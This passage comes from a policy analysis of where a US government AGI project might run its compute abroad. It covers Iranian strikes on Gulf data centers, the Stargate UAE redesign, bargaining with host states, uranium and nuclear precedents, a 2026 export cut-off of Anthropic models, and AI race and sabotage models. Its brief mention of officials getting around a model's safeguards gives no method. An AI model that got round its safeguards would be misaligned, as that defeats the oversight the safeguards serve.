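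Amazon plans for the loss of individual buildings by dividing each of its cloud regions into at least three separate zones, so that customers can keep working if one fails. But all the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon said the damage was more than its backup arrangements were designed to withstand.

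Repairs have been slow. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 disrupted services in the UAE at the end of April. In September Amazon admitted that it couldn't recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Cruise missiles had also hit the Bahrain site by then. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that Iranian state media claimed the missiles destroyed the site, but that claim comes from the attacker's side.

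Most of Amazon's customers had moved elsewhere before they lost anything permanently. A project could move its inference in the same way if it had spare chips in another country. A training run would have to restart from its last saved copy, so the project would need to keep recent copies somewhere else and guard each one.

### Threats to Stargate and the redesign of the campus

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. The National reports that in October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened AI facilities across the region if fighting resumed. Iran has already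 attacked Gulf states for hosting American bases, and it would have even more reason to attack a data center that belonged to an American national project.

The UAE plans to replace the single campus of 26 square kilometers with several smaller sites, according to Reuters, which spoke to six people familiar with the plan. Officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, drone and missile interceptors, and some underground buildings. They may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast, although that part of the country is the closest to Iran.

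Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a decision or what the changes would cost, but its sources expected the first phase to continue with some added protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned. The UAE's ambassador to Washington had already said in May that the country would "harden what needs hardening", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

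Spreading the campus out would limit how much one strike could destroy, but every site would still be in range of Iranian missiles and drones, which can reach the whole country. Bahrain also shows that an attacker can disable several sites in one campaign.

Dispersal would make the campus much less useful for training. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that the cables between chips are effectively part of the computer, so moving the chips apart means they do less useful work for the same money. Ignoring cooling, a single 5 GW cluster could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, about the size of today's largest, in roughly 23 days. If the UAE built ten separate 500 MW sites instead, one site working alone would need nearly eight months. The National points out that each site would also need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling.

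Inference would be affected less, but ten sites would hold at least ten copies of the weights. RAND advises labs to keep all copies on a small number of closely watched systems.

### Power and the age of the chips

Even a safe site needs electricity, and Microsoft gave up its contract at Loughton because of delays in getting it. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the site was due to open in early 2027 and that Nscale is now looking for another source of power. If a government had taken over Microsoft, it would have had to choose whether to wait, pay for another power source or leave.

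The age of the chips affects whether they are worth moving. If new chips become 40% more efficient each year, an existing chip loses value quickly even if it still works. Suppose a chip has four years of use left and spends the first six months in transit and storage. It loses an eighth of its remaining time but about a fifth of its remaining value, because the earliest months are worth the most. If it waits a year for an American building with power, it loses nearly two fifths of that value.

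It therefore makes sense to move new chips if a building is ready for them, and to leave old ones where they are unless the host might seize them.

### Three sites compared

The table applies these criteria to the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, the Nscale site in Narvik and Google's data center in Hamina, Finland. Hamina is an example of a site that an American cloud company owns outright in a treaty ally (Finland joined NATO in 2023).

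| | Abu Dhabi | Narvik | Hamina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the building | G42 | Nscale, with Nordkraft helping to manage it | Google |
| Weights the project could risk there | Older models | Older models | Newer models, after security work |
| Security level | Not public | Not public | Not public, but Google could improve it |
| Joint training with American sites | Impractical | Impractical | Impractical |
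| Exposure to attack | High; Iran has named it as a target | Low so far | About 40 km from Russia |
| Power | First 200 MW almost finished | 100 MW of buildings due in 2027 | Already running |
| Chips | New | New, due in 2027 | Not public, probably of mixed ages |
| Most suitable use | Private company outside the project | Ordinary inference through Microsoft | Inference for the project |

Abu Dhabi has the most planned capacity, but it does badly on control and exposure. The government may also have a weaker position there than OpenAI's announced role as an operator suggests. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease. If that is correct, the government would give up little by staying out. It could leave the site to a private company and license an older model for local users, depending on what the UAE asked for in return.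 Moving the chips would be hard to arrange because the government wouldn't control the building and might not own anything in it.

Narvik is safer from attack, but the government would have few choices there because it would be Microsoft's customer. It could buy ordinary inference for as long as it needed to. To run a secret model there, it would first have to persuade Microsoft and Nscale to give government staff control of part of the building. Now would be a good time to ask, since the site isn't finished.

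Hamina is the only one of the three where all five options would be open, provided the government took over Google's parent company and Finland approved. The government still shouldn't do the main training run there, because the building is an ordinary commercial data center and a fast link to American sites would create a new way to steal the weights. The site's closeness to Russia is another disadvantage, and ships have damaged several cables in the Baltic since 2023. The project could use Hamina for inference as long as it could move the work elsewhere if the site went offline.

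## Bargaining with host governments

Data centers in partner states already give both the host government and Washington leverage, even if the host doesn't own them. The UAE could offer to keep a site running in return for arms or a copy of a model, and Washington could offer to keep supplying chips in return for investment. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* predicted that the Trump administration would use chips as leverage in wider negotiations more than earlier administrations had.

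A host government currently negotiates with an American company that wants computing power and, separately, with the US officials who grant export licenses. If the US government took over the company, it would conduct both negotiations. It could use the licenses to get better terms for the data center, but a dispute over rent could also become a diplomatic dispute.

### What each side can withhold

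| Held by | What it can withhold | How soon it would hurt | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Electricity and physical access | At once | The host loses its own income and local AI services |
| Host | Land and permits | When the site needs to expand | The project can expand elsewhere |
| Host | Investment money | At the next funding round | Other investors may step in |
| Washington | New chips | Within a few years, sooner if the site is half empty | The chips may be meant for American companies |
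| Washington | Software support | Over weeks or months | Local engineers can keep old versions running |
| Washington | Access to models | At once if the company runs them remotely | Other countries' models, or free ones |
| Washington | Security guarantees | In a crisis | American forces may need bases in the host country |

The host's threats work faster, but one host would have limited power over a project with most of its compute at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to oil exporters and think even a single-digit share of the world's compute could cause real harm if someone could credibly take it offline. American-run sites abroad may make up 5% or 6% of the total, but they are spread over many countries, and at 2025 growth rates new American data centers could replace them within weeks. A shutdown would most harm local customers and any work the project couldn't interrupt.

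Washington's main advantage is that host governments have almost nowhere else to get advanced chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. But a complete export ban would also hurt American companies. The UAE deal reportedly allows 500,000 chips a year, of which a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE, according to Just Security. A ban could therefore block four chips for American companies for every one it blocked for G42. Washington could block only G42's share, but that would be a weaker threat.

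Security guarantees are also worth less than before the war with Iran. Phenomenal World (2026) describes the bombing of Amazon's data centers in the Gulf as Iran's response to the American and Israeli war. A host government might conclude that it needs American protection partly because American data centers make it a target.

The balance also depends on the terms of each deal. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships differ considerably in how they divide operational control between American firms and the host. One proposal is a "data embassy", where American law would apply to the data inside a foreign building. This could protect the data from a local court order, but it wouldn't stop the host from cutting off the building's electricity.

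### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described how a host government can gain leverage over a foreign company after the company has built something expensive. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains this theory, the obsolescing bargain. Before it invests, the company can choose between countries, so the host offers it good terms. Once the company has built a mine, for example, it can't take the mine away, so the host can raise taxes, demand a share of the ownership or seize the business. By then, local firms may also have learned enough to run the mine.

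The wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s seemed to confirm this, but some companies protected themselves. Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside Chile, recovered nearly the full value of its investment. According to Eden and colleagues, Anaconda had no domestic allies and got nothing.

The theory has been less accurate outside mining and oil. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained bargaining power after they arrived, because they promised new technology that the government wanted and local suppliers came to depend on them. Eden and colleagues conclude that a company need not lose bargaining power if it keeps bringing in new technology or investment.

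Data centers need new technology unusually often. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building one, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that companies replace this equipment every three to six years. The rest of the cost is for things like the building, cooling and electrical systems. If the energy efficiency of chips improves by 40% a year, a three-year-old chip does only a little over a third as much work as a new one with the same electricity. A host government that seized a data center would therefore need new chips within a few years, probably from the country whose property it had taken.

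The host may also have invested more money in the site than the lab has. G42 is paying for the buildings in Abu Dhabi, which would be worth much less without advanced chips. In that case Vernon's theory applies in reverse, and the American side gains leverage once the host has built the site.

The need to replace fast-ageing chips discourages a host government from applying gradual pressure more reliably than it discourages a sudden seizure in a crisis. The host's leverage is greatest just after a delivery, when the chips are new and already in its territory. If it believed that the next year would decide who controlled AGI, it might not care whether it could replace the chips in four years.

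### A worked example

We use a simple model to show how each side's alternatives affect the price of an agreement. In the model, the US government and the host could jointly operate a 100 MW site in the host country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site of this size in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life, and we assume the same value for the foreign site. The other numbers are invented.

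If the two sides don't agree, the United States moves its chips to other sites, where they are worth $6 billion to it after delays and moving costs. The host rents the building to someone else and makes $2 billion. Together they get $8 billion, so an agreement would create another $2 billion. If they split this equally, the United States ends up with $7 billion and the host with $3 billion. In general, when the site is worth V and the two sides would get A and H without an agreement:

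American result = A + (V − A − H) / 2

| Billions of dollars | US without agreement | Host without agreement | Gain from agreeing | US result | Host result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| American compute is short | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A new chip generation is due | 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Both of these | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Host could keep newly installed chips | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

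If compute is short in the United States because data centers there lack spare power, chips removed from the foreign site may sit in a warehouse for months. That delay lowers the value of the American alternative by $2 billion, and the host gains $1 billion. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that slow permits and a strained grid in the United States are making the Gulf states increasingly indispensable. The count of compute by country suggests that "indispensable" is too strong, but the host in this example does benefit from American delays.

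When a new generation of chips is due, the United States hasn't shipped them yet and can easily send them elsewhere. The host would have to fill the building with older or Chinese chips, so its result falls to $2 billion. If electricity is also short in the United States, the two effects cancel out and both sides get the same as in the starting case.

The host does best when it could keep chips that the United States has just installed. In that case, Vernon's theory applies in full, and the host gets more than half the value. But the estimate that it would gain $4 billion from a seizure is probably too high if it would also lose future chips, investors and American protection.

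Washington also has a reason to prepare, because under the formula it gains $500 million in the negotiation for each $1 billion it adds to the value of its alternative to a deal. A powered building in Texas that raised that value from $4 billion to $6 billion would improve the deal for Washington by $1 billion, even if the project never installed any chips there.

An equal split assumes that both sides are equally able to wait, but a project racing a rival probably wouldn't be. If American compute were scarce and the host took three quarters of the gain instead of half, each side would get $5 billion. The model also assumes that the two sides always reach a deal that would benefit both, but governments sometimes misjudge each other or refuse a good deal because voters would hate it.

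### When the host is also a shareholder

Some host governments also own parts of the labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC has invested in Anthropic. Japan's SoftBank, a private-sector company, held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since bought xAI with its own shares, so a government that wanted to buy out xAI's former investors would now have to buy their SpaceX shares.

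These investments could soon grow. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds are discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Even if they provided all of it at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, they would own less than 4% of the company. That wouldn't give them control, especially since a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board. But Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX and controls G42, so if the US government took over OpenAI, it would have to compensate MGX while negotiating with him over the data center.

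The Takings Clause protects foreign investors as well as American ones. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a Russian company was entitled to compensation for ship contracts that the US government had requisitioned during the First World War, even though it didn't recognize the Soviet government. If the US nationalized OpenAI, a foreign fund with a 1% stake would have a claim worth about $8.5 billion at the March valuation.

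A state-owned fund might have more trouble getting compensated. The clause protects "private property", so a government lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a foreign state's shares. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 1984, when it held that the phrase includes land owned by an American city, but that case didn't involve a foreign state. A federal statute also lets foreigners bring such claims only if their own government allows Americans to sue it. Under Sanders's bill, a fund that owned 1% of a company would be left with 0.5% and perhaps no payment.

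Treaties protect some investors more than others. The US free trade agreement with Singapore requires compensation for expropriation and lets investors take the US government to arbitration. GIC could probably use it, though Washington might invoke the agreement's exception for essential security. A 1953 treaty with Japan requires just compensation, but SoftBank couldn't start an arbitration under it. The United States has no investment treaty in force with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Those governments could complain under general international law, but the process is slow.

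The Gulf funds have weaker legal claims than GIC, but the UAE has more leverage in practice because it can tie MGX's compensation to the data center in Abu Dhabi. If MGX thought it was owed $2 billion more than Washington offered, G42 could try to recover the money by raising the rent or delaying the opening of the next building.

The UAE also has money at stake in the United States. In May 2025, the US Department of Commerce announced that a G42-led consortium would invest in American AI infrastructure. The White House said the UAE had promised to finance or build US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If both countries keep to this, a finished 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would mean at least another 5 GW in the United States. The US could order those data centers frozen, which gives the UAE a reason not to seize anything in Abu Dhabi. This protection is weaker until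 the UAE has spent the money, and Just Security warns that low oil prices or a regional conflict could reduce the investment.

### The Congo uranium agreement

The United States has depended on a foreign host for a secret project before. The Manhattan Project's richest source of uranium was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and the Congo eventually supplied about two thirds of the uranium the project acquired. In 1940, Edgar Sengier, who ran the mining company Union Minière, shipped about 1,200 tons of ore to New York to keep it from the Germans. According to the National Park Service, the ore sat untouched in a Staten Island warehouse for more than two years.

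Once the Army had bought that ore, the United States and Britain wanted to control the rest. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs* (Spaak, 1944) sets out the agreement the two countries reached with Belgium in September 1944, shortly after Allied troops freed Brussels. Belgium guaranteed delivery of 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, and the buyers promised to help Union Minière get the materials it needed to reopen the mine. The buyers also got first refusal on all Congolese uranium until ten years after the contract was complete.

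In return, the United States and Britain promised in clause 9(a) that if they decided to use the ore for commercial energy, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". Belgium couldn't use its own uranium for energy without their agreement. The arrangement was a military secret.

In 1947 Belgium asked how the two governments would carry out their promise. In a memorandum forwarded by Kirk (1947) in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, Spaak called the clause "of paramount importance for Belgium". He also wanted to publish the agreement, because members of parliament kept asking about the uranium. According to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, the United States got 1,440 tons of uranium concentrates from the Congo that year and none from its own mines. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 severely restricted what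 the United States could share in return, even with Britain.

The dispute continued into 1951. In the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*, the buyers argued that they couldn't carry out clause 9(a) yet because commercial atomic energy didn't exist. They had raised the price from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40, and had put or were about to put $13 million into the mine and its surroundings. They offered technical help and $8 million for a Belgian atomic programme. They refused to pay for social programmes in the Congo, partly because the bombs made with Congolese uranium already protected Belgium.

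Belgium answered that the price shouldn't depend only on the cost of production, since the ore had no substitute and might soon run out. The State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium* cites Union Minière's estimate that the buyers were paying $2 to $2.50 more per pound for uranium from Colorado. Belgium also explained that it had left the tax question open in 1944 only because a special tax would have revealed how important uranium was, so secrecy had kept the price low, whether or not the buyers intended that.

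The United States and Britain offered $8 million, or about 40 cents a pound over four years, but Belgium wanted more. It proposed to raise the export tax and have the Congo's government spend part of the revenue on atomic research in Belgium. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) record that the British negotiator doubted research in Belgium would benefit the Congo.

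The Americans had their own reason to prefer a tax, because Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought Congress would provide the money more readily if he could present the tax as one Belgium had already imposed. The commission's *Meeting No. 578* (1951) records that in July it approved a draft settlement that would give the Congo more revenue and Belgium technical assistance.

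Belgium eventually got more help with nuclear energy. In an agreement in the FCDO's *Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), Britain acknowledged the benefit of Congolese ore and promised further cooperation. An American agreement the same year helped Belgium start a nuclear industry. An American-designed power reactor began operating at Mol in 1962, 18 years after the original promise and after the Congo had become independent.

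A government AGI project might make similar promises, offering a host access to its best models, or a share of the benefits, in return for electricity and land today. Belgium's mistake was to accept a promise that left the decision to its partners and set no date or formula for Belgium's share. A careful host would ask which models it would get, how soon after American users it would get them, and what it could do if Washington refused.

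### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Once the ore left the Congo, Belgium no longer controlled it, and the buyers could store it for years. A project can't store computing power, so it needs the host's cooperation every day. This gives a host more leverage than Belgium had.

But the host also has less to offer that the buyer can't get elsewhere. In 1944 the seller had the Shinkolobwe ore, which few other places could match, whereas many countries can supply land and electricity for a data center. The scarce part is the chips, which the buyer brings and whose export Washington controls.

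The price of compute is also easier to settle than the price of uranium was. The buyers pointed out in 1951 that uranium had no world market, so each side could defend a different price. Companies routinely rent AI chips from each other, so a host can compare an American offer with what a commercial customer would pay. A gigawatt data center would also be hard to hide from the host's taxpayers, whereas the three governments kept the uranium contract secret from theirs.

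Belgium spent years asking its partners to honor clause 9(a) while the ore kept leaving the Congo. A host government that felt cheated over access to a model could cut off electricity to the data centers.

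## Judging whether foreign sites could become a rival project

A host government that gave up on bargaining could seize the data center on its territory and start its own AGI project. Aschenbrenner fears this could happen in the Gulf. How serious the threat is depends on whether the host would only run a model that someone else trained or try to train better ones year after year, which takes far more resources.

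### What a rival would need

To run a copied model, a host needs working chips, electricity, readable weights and engineers who can operate a large cluster. A seized site that had been serving customers might already have all of these, unless the lab had erased the weights. The host might get the model running again within weeks.

The copy would soon be outdated, though. If the largest training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, then after two years the newest American model will have been trained with 16 to 25 times as much compute as the copy. The host could also download a fairly good model for free, so by seizing the site it would gain only the stolen model's lead over the best free one, for as long as that lead lasted.

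To stay at the frontier, a host would also need:

- enough chips for the largest training runs, and more for experiments
- a steady supply of new chips to replace the old ones
- researchers who have trained large models before
- training data, including records of how people use AI products, most of which belong to American companies
- power for each new cluster
- a government willing to pay for all this for years and to risk losing American chips, models and military protection.

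Getting enough chips would be hard in itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe seem to have less computing power together than a single Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. If the world's AI compute triples in 2026, the European Union's share of under 5% will come to at most 2.4 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 200 MW site, that much compute could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. The largest run today probably takes at least 5 × 10²⁷, so the EU would have to commandeer about 60% of its compute for more than three months to match it. A year later it would need 80% to 100% of its compute, leaving little or nothing for experiments.

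### How Britain built a bomb without American help

Britain's atomic bomb programme is the closest precedent for a partner that lost access to an American project and then built its own. Britain had started work on the bomb first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for one. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the Americans to take the idea seriously. By the end of 1942 the American effort was much larger, and its leaders began to withhold information from the British.

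Churchill and Roosevelt settled the quarrel at Quebec in August 1943. Under the Quebec Agreement, neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties. Churchill also let the president decide what share of the commercial benefits would be fair to Britain. About two dozen scientists from Britain then went to Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb, and others worked elsewhere on the project. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

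It ended within two years. In August 1946, President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to share most nuclear information with any foreign country. Very few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreements when they voted for it. The same law, formally the Atomic Energy Act, made it so hard for Belgium to collect on its uranium promise.

In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided in secret that Britain would build its own atomic bomb. Two senior ministers had objected to the cost at an earlier meeting, and Attlee left them out of this one. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted Britain to have a bomb so that no American could talk down to its ministers. Parliament heard of the decision only in May 1948, in a brief answer to a question.

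William Penney, a mathematician who had been at Los Alamos, led the design work. The government built reactors at Windscale in northwest England to make plutonium. On 3 October 1952 Britain exploded its first bomb inside an old warship off the coast of Western Australia. The yield was about 25 kilotons, similar to the American bombs of 1945. Britain was still years behind the United States, which tested a hydrogen device about 400 times as powerful four weeks later.

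Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite. In July 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" itself. Only Britain qualified. Its bombs therefore helped it regain American cooperation, as did fear of the Soviet Union and the American wish to base missiles in Britain. Britain later chose to buy its submarine missiles from the United States. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) compares that dependence with Britain's dependence on American AI.

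### What Britain had that a host would lack

The main difference is what the people involved know. Penney and his colleagues had worked on the American bomb and remembered much of how it was made. The staff of a rented data center have valuable skills, such as cooling the machines and replacing broken parts, but they may never have trained a large model.

Britain had also been receiving half of the Congo's uranium output since 1946 and kept a stockpile at home. Unlike a stockpile of chips, the uranium didn't become obsolete.

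Nuclear weapons also became obsolete more slowly than AI models do. A 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1952, when Britain first tested its own. A seven-year-old AI model today would be GPT-2, which struggled to stay on one subject for a page. If a host took seven years to match today's frontier models, it would probably have nothing that the United States feared or wanted.

A host has two advantages over Britain in 1947. Penney had to reconstruct a bomb design partly from memory, while a host that stole a model's weights would have the finished product. AI research also leaks more easily than nuclear secrets did, because researchers publish papers and change employers. These advantages would help a host run one good model, but it would still need what Britain had to make the next one.

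### What happened when Washington cut off two models

In June 2026 partner governments learned how suddenly they could lose access to an American model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, but it left its other models running. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

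Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government didn't offer a fuller account. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls without having explained them. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that something similar could happen.

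The order took effect without anyone seizing or closing a foreign data center. Anthropic controlled the models, so it could turn them off everywhere, and there are no reports of a host government trying to keep a copy running. Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access* reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic couldn't cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans. That protection might not last, because a government-owned lab could build nationality checks into its products in advance.

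Britain first asked for an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that a minister told the House of Lords Britain would try to develop technologies "that no one else can do without". This is more a plan to bargain with the United States than to compete with it.

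Fakti, citing the Financial Times, reports that the British government later ordered an urgent study of what losing American models would cost the economy. Fakti also mentions £1.1 billion for hardware and a £500 million fund for British AI. Britain had announced the fund in 2025, so the cut-off can't have caused it. The £1.1 billion (a little over $1.4 billion) would rent 300 MW of compute for about five weeks at the price Anthropic agreed with SpaceX.

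British bargaining had some success. The White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. It relented in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", quoted in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

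The European Commission complained about unequal treatment, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The French minister for European affairs, Benjamin Haddad, wanted Europe to invest more and stop depending on technology that others control, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. In its July action plan on AI and cybersecurity, the Commission acknowledged that most frontier AI development happens outside the EU, as Sevenard and Cook note in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

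European researchers disagreed about what to do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok calls for a joint effort like the one that created the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, using data center investments and trade threats as leverage. Jonas Geiping adds that the French lab Mistral has "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacks the data centers and power plants it would need. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building large AI sites, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a year later construction hadn't begun on any of them.

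Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the United States should explain its restrictions on AI use, according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). She also said the rights of the Japanese government and some banks to use Anthropic's models hadn't changed, although the company had switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks after the order, the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched a model as an alternative to Anthropic's, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). The order may have affected how Sakana marketed the model, but two weeks is too short to develop it from scratch.

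South Korea also planned to build its own models before the cut-off. In 2025 it started a state-backed competition that gives companies chips. Four firms remained in June, and two winners are due by early 2027, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. But some direct evidence suggests that the order strengthened Korean resolve. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that worries about access sped up work on a national model for cybersecurity. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that in August the new policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, cited the June controls as a reason to keep developing frontier models at home, though he also wanted to review whether the competition was still viable.

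The UAE moved closer to the United States. In July Washington gave it the same export status as close allies and let its two main AI computing companies buy advanced chips without a license until 6 April 2027. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), the companies will have to apply for approval after that date unless they have become US companies, and nobody has defined what would qualify them as such. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that the Emirati ambassador described his country as fully committed to American technology.

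### Whether another project would make the race more dangerous

Even a rival project that never won could do harm by making the leading project less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's care. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

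Suppose everyone knows how skilled each team is, and the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount d. If the leader takes care s, the second team can win only by taking less care than s − d. Winning that way is worth almost s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team won't try to overtake as long as (1 − e)s is at least as large as s − d. The most care the leader can take without losing is therefore

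s = d / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's level of care is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

A third team makes no difference here if it is behind the second and no more hostile. If China were in second place, a weaker South Korean project wouldn't make the United States any less careful. A partner state would do more damage by letting China copy the American model, which would shrink the US lead. Extra teams can increase the danger when teams know less about each other. But Armstrong and colleagues find that better information can also increase the danger, because teams that know they are close may take more risks.

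The model treats care only as a disadvantage, although a well-tested AI system might also be more useful. In the model, teams also can't inspect each other's work, share safety research or agree to pause. Allies could do all three, so a friendly second project might be safer in practice than in the model.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI would act to stop it. It would spy on the project, then hack its training runs, and as a last resort bomb its data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They think an American Manhattan Project for AI would invite such attacks, since China could see the huge site and wouldn't accept being permanently weaker.

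If they are right, sites in partner states could be attractive targets, because bombing a building in the Gulf carries less risk of war with the United States than bombing one in Kansas. Iran's strikes on Amazon show that a state will hit data centers during a war, but no evidence suggests that Iran was trying to stop an AI project.

The threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. The attacker has to know when a project is close to success, and much of the progress may come from ideas, which satellites can't see. Sabotage usually only delays a project, and the victim can retaliate. Private labs close to superintelligence might provoke the same attacks. The United States wouldn't need to sabotage a partner state's project at first, because it could stop the supply of chips.

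### Which hosts could compete

The table's ratings are rough. A strong rating in one row doesn't make up for a weak one in another. For example, spare electricity is no use without chips. The table omits training data, the factor on which the hosts differ least. All of them can collect public text, and none has as many AI users to learn from as the American labs.

| | UAE | Britain | France and the EU | Japan | South Korea |
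|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in place | Weak: first 200 MW almost finished | Weak: large projects paused or delayed | Weak: under 5% of world compute | Weak: small clusters by American standards | Weak: no major cluster known to be running |
| Supply of new chips | Weak: license-free only until April 2027 | Weak: designs chips but makes few | Medium: makes essential chipmaking machines | Medium: makes materials and equipment | Medium: makes memory and some processors |
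| Its own models | Weak: small models | Weak: the best belong to Google | Medium: Mistral, but far behind | Weak: Sakana AI and others | Medium: four firms in a state competition |
| Researchers | Weak: recruits many abroad | Strong: Google DeepMind and universities | Medium: many, but spread out | Medium | Medium |
| Power | Strong: about 22 months to build | Weak: about 34 months | Strong in France, weak in Germany | Medium: imports most of its fuel | Weak: about 40 months |
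| Will to compete | Weak: committed to American technology | Weak: mainly wants access | Medium: agrees on the aim but not the method | Medium: large subsidies but close US ties | Strong: pays for national models |

None of the five could keep up with an American project today. The EU has the best chance of catching up over a decade, especially if British researchers joined. France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of about 10 GW, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the member states would have to pool their money and agree on sites, and so far they have mostly collected proposals.

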